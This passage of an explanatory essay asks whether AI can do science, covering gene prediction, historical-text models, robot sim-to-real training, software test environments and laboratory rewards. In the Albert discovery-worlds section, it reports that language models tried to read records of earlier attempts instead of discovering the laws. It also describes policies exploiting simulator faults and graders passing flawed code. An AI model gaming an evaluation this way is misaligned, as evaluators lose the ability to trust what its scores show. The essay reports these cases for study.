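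Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues based one of their tests on an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes in pairs, and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. The team trained the networks on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. Keeping the test pairs out of the training data prevented the most obvious kind of leakage.

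The rival method was almost trivial. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that turning up both will multiply it by six. None of the seven deep-learning models beat it. The method assumes that genes never interact, so it misses every case in which two genes together have an unexpected effect, and those cases are a major reason for doing the experiment. None of the models predicted these interactions better than a forecast that nothing would change.

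The networks again did not consistently beat simple methods on single genes missing from the training data. The best results came from a simple linear model trained on other experiments in which biologists had altered genes. Training on unaltered cells helped only slightly. We would expect this from Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, because data from unaltered cells show which genes are active together but often not which gene controls which.

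Later in 2025, Miller and colleagues replied that common measures of error reward forecasts that stay close to the average, and that several deep models beat such forecasts on better measures. The models may therefore have learned something, but they cannot yet replace an experiment that alters two genes and observes the result.

### Which idea will work?

Machine learning has an advantage over biology here, because researchers publish thousands of experiments a year that compare methods on the same standard tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would score higher. They trained it on about 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs from papers published after the original model's training data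 ended.

The trained system chose correctly 77% of the time. Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, the system scored 64% and human experts scored 49%. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on new, unpublished ideas, so it could not have seen the answers in a paper, and it scored about 64%.

The records of past experiments evidently contained lessons that neither the experts nor the untrained models had learned. Predictions that are right 64% of the time could help a laboratory decide which idea to try first, but a laboratory that relied on them instead of running the experiment would be wrong more than a third of the time. These models are old, and stronger ones may do better.

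### Models that have never heard of relativity

Modern models have read about every famous discovery, so there is no later paper to test them against. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates known discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary, to see whether a model can work out the solution or is only reciting it. But a model may still recognise the discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to forget everything after a certain year does not work reliably either.

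The alternative is to train a model only on old text. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes several attempts at such tests. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. Its output was mostly plausible prose in the style of the period, with no physics in it.

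Collections of old text can also contain later information. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, talkie, on material from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1960, and that library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. The team trained a classifier to remove such material, but facts about the Second World War and the United Nations still got through. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that later information can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation, so they limited their example answers to words that appear in the historical sources.

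These failures are weak evidence of what a strong model could do. Hla's model has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Even talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than a twentieth of what Olmo 3 trained on. Much of the old text also contains scanning errors. For talkie, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model as capable as today's best would probably need more text than survives from before 1911, at least with current training methods.

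In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that Einstein had too few observations to arrive at general relativity by finding patterns in them. Einstein could not deduce its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. He needed *abduction*, the invention of a new explanation, and Zahavy believes language models are structurally unable to do this. But it is hard to see why a system that learns from patterns in text could not also learn to invent explanations. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, regards the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 as a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions. Mullainathan adds that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature.

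A model can learn from plenty of relevant data and still not learn what explains it. Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planets, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It learned to predict where the planets would go next. But when the researchers tested what law it had learned, they got a different wrong law for each planetary system.

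## How does training in a physics simulator differ from learning in the physical world?

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error falls over thousands of times. No existing data shows what that robot does after every possible stumble, so its developers have to produce new data. They can let the robot fall on a real floor, or they can write a simulator and train a simulated robot in it. OpenAI used a simulator to teach a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hand's *policy*, the program that chooses its movements, gathered simulated experience in several months that would have taken a single real hand about 13,000 years.

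Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, survey the many ways in which simulated practice differs from practice on a real machine. The main ones are:

| | In a simulator | On a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | As fast as the computer can calculate | One second per second |
| Copies | Thousands at once | One per machine bought |
| Starting again | Instant, from any position | Someone has to pick up the robot |
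| True state | The program has the exact values | Sensors give an estimate |
| Reward | The program computes it from the exact values | A person or a sensor has to judge |
| Wear | None, unless someone models it | Gears loosen and batteries weaken |
| Danger | A crash costs nothing | A crash can break the robot or hurt someone |
| Noise | Usually simple and repeatable | Complicated, and different on every run |

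Swift, a drone-racing system, learned to fly by training on 100 simulated drones at once. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, report that it completed 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. If each step covers a hundredth of a second, that is more than eleven days of flying. Real practice is much slower. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, had four robots practise folding T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each round. At up to 200 seconds an attempt, a round gave them at most about 17 hours of experience.

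When a simulated drone hit a gate, the program deducted 5 points and restarted it in mid-flight at a random gate. With the laundry, people had to decide whether each item was properly folded and then set up the next attempt. During training, the part of Swift that judged its progress also received the drone's exact position and speed, but the part that flew the drone never received them, because a real drone has to estimate them from a camera and motion sensors.

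The real hand also changed over time. Its tendons, the cables that pull the fingers, kept wearing out until the team redesigned some of the parts. One policy had averaged about 19 successful turns of a block in a row, but it completed only four when the team ran it again later, presumably because the equipment had changed.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a walking robot earns one point for every step it stays on its feet. Learning algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a *discount factor* γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, the discounted total for a robot that never falls is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

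Suppose the simulated floor has slightly too much grip. The simulated robot never falls, but the real one has a 0.5% chance of slipping at each step and cannot get up. The predicted value from simulation is 100, but the real value is about 67.

To measure such a mismatch, researchers add up the differences between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to each possible next state. This sum is the *L1 distance*, ε. Here the probability of staying up differs by 0.005 and so does the probability of falling, so ε is 0.01. The *simulation lemma*, which dates from 2002, limits how far off the predicted value of any policy can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator computes them correctly, and ε is the largest mismatch for any state and action, then

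error in predicted value ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99, this comes to about 5 points out of 100 for ε = 0.001 and about 50 for ε = 0.01.

The limit contains a square because the number of steps that matter, roughly 1/(1 − γ) (100 in this example), counts twice. The simulator can go wrong at any of these steps, and each mistake can spoil the reward at every later step. Looking ten times as far ahead therefore makes the limit about a hundred times larger. Errors in computing the reward do less harm, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, because a wrong score at one step does not put the robot in the wrong place for the next.

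Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma in this form and show that its limit is too high because, in effect, it allows a robot that has already fallen to fall again. Their corrected limit is about 4.7 points for ε = 0.001 and 33 for ε = 0.01. The robot on the slippery floor reaches the second limit exactly, so no lower limit is possible without further assumptions. They also show that the best policy in the simulator can score below the best real policy by up to twice the limit.

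These are worst cases. A simulator that makes some falls too likely and others too unlikely may still predict the total well.

### Exploiting the simulator

Training in a simulator tends to favor behavior that the simulator overrates, because the algorithm searches for whatever scores highest there. Suppose 1,000 ways of walking would all score 50 in reality, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The one that looks best will typically score about 82 in the simulator, but its real score is still 50. The algorithm chose it because the simulator overrated it. A longer search would typically find an even larger overestimate.

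*Evolutionary algorithms* make random changes to designs and keep the best ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Karl Sims used one to try to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps and used a simple approximation to calculate the motion in each step. The approximation worked well for ordinary movements, but its errors built up when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies rapidly, which gave them energy from nowhere and drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

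Another simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground during each long step. The simulator then pushed these cells back out, and the creatures used the pushes to vibrate across the floor.

Robot navigation has had the same problem. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Kadian and colleagues in which simulated robots learned shortcuts through space that no real robot could cross. When a robot hit a wall, the simulator let it slide along the surface, whereas a real robot would have stopped. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that running such a policy on real hardware can endanger the robot and people nearby.

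### Measuring, randomising and correcting

Developers usually begin by measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator to match. OpenAI's team sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and compared how the joints moved. In the simulator, the last two joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bent first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger and tuned them until the simulated joints moved more like the real ones. Swift's developers modelled the drone's battery, because the motors slow down as its voltage drops.

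Some properties, such as the friction between the pieces inside a Rubik's cube, are too hard to measure. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator varies these properties from one attempt to the next, along with others such as weight, delay and lighting. A policy that works in thousands of simulated worlds has a better chance of working in the real one. Akkaya and colleagues found that randomisation also helped their vision network judge a real cube's orientation. Without it, the network's error was about 4 degrees for a simulated cube and 129 degrees for a real one. With it, the error was 6.5 degrees for the simulated cube and 7.8 degrees for the real one.

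It is hard to choose manually how much to vary the simulation. In a simpler task, the robot hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times in a row. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The team then wrote a program that began with a single simulated world and widened the ranges as the policy improved. With the same training time, the average on the real hand rose to 13.3, and with much more training, to 32.0.

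On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a sequence of 15 face turns in 6 of 10 real attempts, and one of 26, the most that any scrambled cube needs, in 2 of 10. The policy trained with hand-picked ranges completed neither sequence. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. Sensors inside the cube also measured how far each face had turned. When the best policy relied on cameras for this instead, it completed the shorter sequence twice and never completed the longer one.

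The policy used its memory to adapt to the cube it was holding. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased its memory halfway through, it slowed down and had to adapt again. The real hand could still make several moves in a row while wearing a rubber glove, though the policy had never trained with one. Randomisation had therefore taught the policy something like the skill that Lampinen and colleagues found in their imitators, which was to find out how an unfamiliar system behaves by acting on it.

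Swift's developers used data from real flights to correct their simulator, rather than randomising how the simulated drone flew. They made three flights, about 50 seconds in all, while cameras around the track recorded the drone's exact movements. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and changed the simulator to add the difference. To correct the forces on the drone, the simulator averaged the errors from the five most similar moments in the recordings. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were less regular, so the simulator drew them at random from a statistical model fitted to the flights. Swift then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

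Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its best race time was half a second faster than any of theirs. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested three other methods, including one that used domain randomisation, in simulations with realistic air forces or sensor errors. None of them finished a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because only Swift had the flight data. When they gave the other methods the data on sensor errors, all three improved, but only Swift finished the track reliably.

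The corrections applied to one drone on one track. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots often do.

### Practising on real robots

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence trained one on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot. Demonstrations alone rarely make a robot better than the demonstrator, so the team then had the robots practise.

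People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how much longer the task would take. Actions that did better than this estimate were labeled "positive" and the rest "negative". The model trained on all the actions and their labels, and when the robot was in use, the team prompted the model for positive actions.

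Practice more than doubled successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In another test, the robots had been folding a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, they folded it correctly 97% of the time.

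That is far less practice than 13,000 years, but it was enough because the demonstrations had already brought the robots close to success. A robot that started with random arm movements would almost never fold a shirt, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. People still had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene, so the number of attempts depended on their labour as well as on the robots.

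Physical Intelligence has since combined these skills in a single model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model matches the separately practised models on laundry, espresso and boxes. It also folded T-shirts 80% of the time on an industrial robot for which the team had collected no folding data. But it could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps.

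The start-up Sunday reports that its robot Memo folds laundry with a 99.1% success rate in homes it has never entered before. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) says that Memo first learned from people wearing sensor gloves, and that a fleet of robots then practised in the company's office. Sunday does not yet consider Memo reliable at vacuuming, fastening zips or making coffee.

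Such figures are imprecise when they come from few trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot which succeeds in 90% of 70 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. By the same method, the robot hand's two successes in ten with the fully scrambled cube are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight and remove most of this uncertainty, but only for the success rate in simulation.

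### Simulators that generate video

Developers can train a neural network to predict what a robot's camera will see after each motor command, instead of writing equations for a simulator. This network, called a *world model*, outputs video. The Decoder article *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes one that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video and was then trained on a particular robot. The model generates ten frames a second and stays stable for more than a minute.

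World models are already good at ranking policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a test of eight policies inside a world model, with a language model judging the videos. The scores correlated at 0.989 with results from real robots, and the whole comparison took 100 hours on one graphics chip. A developer could use such a test to decide which policy to try on a real robot.

Scores from world models tend to be too high. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies did slightly better in its world model than in reality, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same in both world models it compared. World models can also rank policies incorrectly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that gets into new situations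 or exploits a fault in the model, as the twitching swimmers did.

One reason for the high scores is that world models often show a robot succeeding when it has failed. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test called WorldOracle, in which researchers gave seven world models the starting images and motor commands from real runs. In one run, the real arm missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the object it was handling. Errors also grew with time, as the simulation lemma would suggest. Cosmos 3's score for visual accuracy fell from 54 over the first 30 seconds to 27 over complete runs, although the score of another model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell only from 74 to 63.

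The error probably comes from the demonstrations used to train world models. People record demonstrations to show a robot what to do, so in nearly all of them the object moves when the gripper closes on it. The training data therefore includes few missed grasps.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, dealt with this by running their policy on a real robot and adding the results, including the failures, to the world model's training data. They then used the improved model to generate extra practice for the policy. The real robot's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, including 11.6 from the generated practice. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The policy still failed about half the time on Push-T, the hardest of the four.

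Developers can also divide the work of simulation between equations and a neural network. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released new versions of Cosmos 3. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one version in which a conventional physics simulator calculates which objects touch, and the network only turns the result into realistic camera images. If a simulated gripper misses a piece of fruit, the simulator, not the network, determines whether the fruit moves.

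### Which physics transfers?

Skills that involve moving rigid objects transfer well from simulators to the physical world. A few properties, such as mass, shape and speed, are enough to predict how a rigid object moves, and developers can measure most of them. Flying and walking robots also check their position many times a second, so they can correct a small error before it grows. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, four-legged robots trained in simulators now walk robustly over difficult ground. But Swift's developers could not calculate the air forces on the drone from basic physics and had to fit formulas to flight data.

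Contact is harder to simulate, because whether a finger grips a cup or slips off can depend on tiny differences in pressure and friction. To save time, simulators often treat contact as happening at single points and simplify friction, which can make a grasp look firmer or shakier than it would be in reality. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes a small test in which a robot had to close a drawer. Reinforcement learning in a simulator made the robot's movements more direct, but it succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts both before and after this training.

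Soft materials and fluids are even harder to simulate. A shirt can crumple in many ways, and most robot simulators assume that objects do not bend. Turbulent air and water are chaotic, like the weather. These difficulties help explain why the robots that fold laundry and pour coffee practised on real shirts and espresso machines.

More detailed physics does not always help. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* cites a 2022 finding by Truong and colleagues that robots trained to navigate in a cruder simulator can do better in the real world. Their cruder simulator moved the robot without calculating the forces on its legs. It ran faster, so the robot got more practice, and it contained fewer questionable details for the policy to rely on.

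Chemistry is a harder case. Randomisation can account for errors in a reaction's calculated speed, just as it does for unknown friction, but not for a side reaction that nobody thought to include. An algorithm searching for the highest simulated yield may well choose conditions in which that side reaction dominates.

Learned corrections could help with the missing reaction, but they need measurements. Swift's corrections to the forces on the drone were based on 800 to 1,000 data points, which took less than a minute to collect. A chemist running one reaction a day would need more than two years to collect as many.

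## Can language models learn to do science in software environments?

Software is a convenient place to train language models because a computer can test a program in seconds. If a model could learn there to form, test and revise ideas, it might need far fewer attempts in a real laboratory.

### How developers build and score software tasks

Many coding tasks begin with a real project in which programmers have already fixed a bug. The environment's builder restores the version from before the fix and gives it to the model with the original bug report. The verifier then checks the model's work by running tests that the broken program fails and the programmers' repaired version passes. SWE-bench, a well-known test of coding ability, works this way. Other environments take more labour. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, where one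 engineer may spend a week on a single environment to correct one weakness in a leading model.

In a computer-use task, the environment is a virtual computer that the model operates by moving the mouse and typing. Suppose the task is to add up last month's expenses in a spreadsheet and email the total to a colleague. When the model finishes, a script checks the spreadsheet and the outbox. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a collection of computer-use tasks, and needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of the usual delays. That is slow for software, but a developer can run 128 virtual computers in parallel and collect 128 attempts in the same time.

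The score covers only what the verifier checks. According to Reed, the people who maintain the projects in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A repair can pass every test and still be hard to read, or repeat code that exists elsewhere in the project, and the maintainers have to keep working with that code. Similarly, the script that checks the expenses would pass a model that sent the right total in a rude email.

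These tasks also leave out much of science, because somebody knew what a correct result would look like before the model started. A scientist has to choose what to investigate and then find an answer that nobody knows yet. Researchers can get closer to this in software by inventing a world whose laws are not in any model's training data.

### Albert's five worlds

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built five such worlds at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each has about five hidden laws that differ from those on Earth. An invented example of such a law is that heavy balls fall more slowly than light ones whenever the room is warm. A model can act on a world and measure it with three to six simulated instruments. Rowstron and Chadha keep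 the laws secret so that future models aren't trained on them.

Every model worked inside the same program, Albert, which made it play several roles:

- The Explorer takes some first measurements, perhaps by dropping a few balls.
- The Theorist reads the results and proposes several hypotheses, some bolder than others, with an experiment to test each.
- The Director picks the hypothesis most worth testing, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
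- The Technician carries out the chosen experiment without changing the plan.
- The Chronicler summarises old results when the record becomes too long for the model to read at once.

The Explorer works only at the beginning, and the other roles then repeat until the Director submits a theory. After 24 hours, the Director must submit the best theory so far. Because the roles are separate, Rowstron and Chadha can often tell whether a failure came from a poor hypothesis, a badly chosen experiment or a detail lost in a summary.

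Language models from two companies compared each submitted theory with the true laws and counted the matches, and people checked many of the counts. Each tested model tried each world three times, and only its best attempt counted, which raises the score of an unreliable model. A model that finds all the laws in one attempt out of three on average has a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The scoring also ignores false claims, so a theory with three true laws and two false ones scores the same as one with only the three true laws.

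GPT-5.5 found all five chemical laws and all but one of the causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the chemical laws. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five laws, and there were some laws that no model in the study found. GPT-5.5's total was at most about 18 out of 25. Models released in the six months before the study came out in June 2026 did much better than older ones.

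The models worked out laws that contradicted their training. This counts against the view, which Rowstron and Chadha often heard from sceptics, that a language model can only derive simple variations on laws it has already seen. But the worlds were small, and the instruments could measure everything that mattered in them, which a scientist studying a real forest can't count on.

In some early runs, models tried to read records of previous attempts left on the computer instead of working out the laws from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha blocked access because they wanted to measure discovery. They do not regard reading the records as cheating in a moral sense, since old records are good evidence and a sensible scientist would consult them. In a training environment, the same leak would do more harm, because rewards would train the model to search for files.

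### Forty ingredients and a budget

Experiments in the five worlds take time but carry no other penalty. In another test by Rowstron and Chadha, each experiment after the first 15 lowers the final score. The model has to design an imaginary alloy by setting 40 numbers between 0 and 1. The ingredients interact in unexpected ways, and trying every combination of just one high and one low value for each number would take about a trillion experiments.

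Each experiment gives readings of the alloy's conductivity, hardness, heat resistance and corrosion resistance, all with random errors. The final score depends on the alloy's true quality, so a model that submits an alloy because of one lucky reading will score lower than the reading suggested. The model can repeat the measurement to check, but it may have to pay for another experiment.

Two OpenAI models and two Google models each made 50 attempts in each of four setups. In the simplest, they could only run experiments. In the others, they could also write programs, keep notes from one attempt to the next, or do both. Writing and running a program counted the same as running one experiment. The notes could contain general advice, such as to repeat a promising measurement, but not the settings that had worked.

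The extra tools helped surprisingly little. When the models could write programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The Gemini models often wrote complex programs to search all 40 dimensions at once, and many ran out of time or memory. GPT-5.4 was more likely to use its free experiments, keep the best alloy and try small changes to it. When GPT-5.4 also had notes from earlier attempts, its average fell to 22.5 experiments.

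For comparison, Rowstron and Chadha studied the problem and then used a coding tool to help write an ordinary optimiser that runs without a language model. They argue that if a model can't come close to such a program, its reasoning in words and its separate calls to instruments hurt its performance more than they help. However, the comparison favours the optimiser because Rowstron and Chadha knew exactly what to vary and what to maximise. In real research, the list of ingredients may be incomplete, and the goal may change, for example when a customer needs a lighter alloy. A language model might be able to respond to such changes, which a fixed optimiser cannot do.

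The alloy test also suggests how training in software could teach a model to keep running experiments for too long. When another run takes almost no time or resources, the model has little reason to learn when to stop.

### Games without instructions

Newer models score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive discovery. It consists of small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes, so each action is a small experiment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

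The same model did much worse when Chen and colleagues asked it to diagnose failing greenhouses and other simulated production systems. Games designed for people offer fairly few possible actions and show their effects immediately, while a greenhouse has many controls whose effects can mask one another. The high score on the games is strong evidence that models can learn rules by acting, but weaker evidence that they can choose well among many expensive experiments.

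### Using the physical result as the reward

A developer can take the score from a real laboratory instead of an invented world, as Periodic Labs plans to do. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus explains how this would change the training of language models. The first version of ChatGPT learned from people's preferences between answers, which could not be used to check whether a calculation was correct. Later rewards for mathematics and code were based on correctness. Periodic wants to add rewards based on experiments, and Fedus says "Nature is our RL environment", where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

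Periodic started with powders because the work is simple enough for robots. A robot mixes powdered ingredients and puts them in a furnace, where they react to form a new material, and instruments measure the product. One of the company's goals is a superconductor that works at ordinary pressure above about 135 kelvin (−138 °C), the current record. A model could propose a recipe and receive a higher reward if the product keeps zero electrical resistance up to a higher temperature.

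Fedus doubts that published results could replace this laboratory. One of his engineers looked up a physical property and found reported values that differed by many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can learn how widely they vary, but not which is right. In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he adds that a sentence such as "we synthesised this material" can leave out a million choices. He also imagines a superintelligent system that has read everything, discarded the contradictions and run its own simulations. He says it would still have several hypotheses about the world and would have to do an experiment to choose between them. The sealed machine with two lights also left hypotheses that only an experiment could decide between.

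Time is the main limit on rewards from physical experiments. Radical AI, a New York company with a similar plan, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*. Some builders of software environments plan for 128 attempts at each task, which would take Radical AI about five days. At 25 alloys a day, the experiments needed to train a model on 1,000 such tasks would take 14 years.

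| | Software task | Physical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds for a set of tests, about 40 minutes for a task in OSWorld 2.0 | Often hours or days |
| Number of trials | Thousands at once, with enough computers | More than 25 alloys a day at Radical AI |
| Cost of another trial | Computing time | Computing time, ingredients, instruments and staff |
| Noise | A program usually gives the same result twice | Results vary with the sample and the instrument |
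| Known answer | Usually needed to write the tests | Not needed |

Chemists can run many more trials if each one is very small. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a project on a reaction that drug chemists use but have struggled to run reliably. GPT-5.4 suggested that a mild oxidant would help, and an automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one ran 10,080 reactions in tiny volumes. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%.

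Those reactions came in two rounds, so the model had only one chance to revise the plan after seeing results. Ten thousand simultaneous trials can cover many combinations of ingredients, but they cannot replace a long series in which each experiment builds on the previous result. The tiny volumes also tend to give lower yields than larger ones. To check the finding, human chemists tried 14 combinations by hand at normal scale, and the yield improved in 11. The model used the measurements to plan its next experiments, as a human chemist would, while Periodic's scheme would also use them to change the model itself.

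Cubuk says that a measured property is hard to hack. It is harder to fake than a pass on a set of software tests, but a person or program still has to interpret the measurement. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported in a paper that it had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned it. If a program misidentifies an old material as new, a reward based on the experiment will train the model to make more of the old material.

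### What Periodic has shown so far

Periodic's first model, Neon, helps with this problem of interpretation. When X-rays hit a crystal, they scatter most strongly at certain angles, and each material has its own pattern. A sample from a furnace often contains several materials, so their patterns overlap. 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Periodic tested Neon on 134 patterns that even experts find difficult. Neon succeeded on 55.3% of them, and Claude Fable 5.1 on about 40%. GPT-6 Astra also did worse than Neon and cost about seven dollars per problem, compared with Neon's four.

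Periodic chose these problems itself, and they resemble the work Neon was trained to do, so it prepared another 198 problems about combinations of elements it had removed from the training data. These were easier, but Neon still did better than the leading general models, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its whole lead. The rival models also had Periodic's scientific tools, which make a large difference. At a similar cost per problem, a system with those tools solved 3.8 times as many problems as one built on Claude Code with standard X-ray software.

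Neon trained on a mixture of papers, code and laboratory results, using at most 1,300 specialised chips in its final training. Its success is good evidence that a few months of new measurements can teach a model something that a much larger general model has not learned from the internet. But reading an X-ray pattern is a different skill from choosing experiments, and Periodic has not yet shown that physical rewards make a model better at choosing them. Contrary Research attributed the company's rising value in June 2026 to early commercial success, not to a demonstrated scientific breakthrough.

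The laboratory's capacity to analyze data also fell short sooner than its founders expected. 机器之心 reports that soon after a small version of the laboratory opened, its scientists told Fedus they could not make sense of all the data. Models can keep working on old results while the next samples are in the furnace. Better analysis may let a laboratory learn more from each experiment, even if the experiments are no faster.

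### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a general argument for such training in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They hold that a system that imitates people cannot go far beyond what people know, and that developers are running out of good human data. They think future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on the effects of those actions in the world.

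Silver and Sutton contrast rewards based on measured outcomes with rewards from people who judge a plan before anyone has tried it. A reviewer who reads a new exercise plan can reward only what already seems sensible, while a reward for lowering resting heart rate can favor a plan that no reviewer would have approved. Their idea of experience includes non-physical interaction, such as that of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But they also expect the physical world to slow progress, because even a drug designed by an AI system needs trials that take time.

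### How much practice has to happen in the real world?

Reed thinks nearly all of it does. He argues against the idea that AI systems could take over AI research, improve one another inside a data centre and soon surpass people at everything. He expects such systems to get better mainly at their own tests. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

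Reed's argument starts from the difference between doing a task and writing about it. The internet contains programmers' actual code, but it has negotiators' memoirs rather than records of their negotiations. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. He says Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but is not very good at playing it. A more efficient learner would not solve this problem, because it would still have nothing relevant to learn from.

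Reed does not think simulation can supply the missing practice either, because automated researchers cannot write a reliable test for a job they don't yet understand. Some of the facts they need also don't exist until somebody acts. Customers may not know what they would pay for a new product until they see it in a shop, so a simulator cannot contain the answer. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises made similar arguments about central planning. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their systems to work throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of it themselves, and that either will take time.

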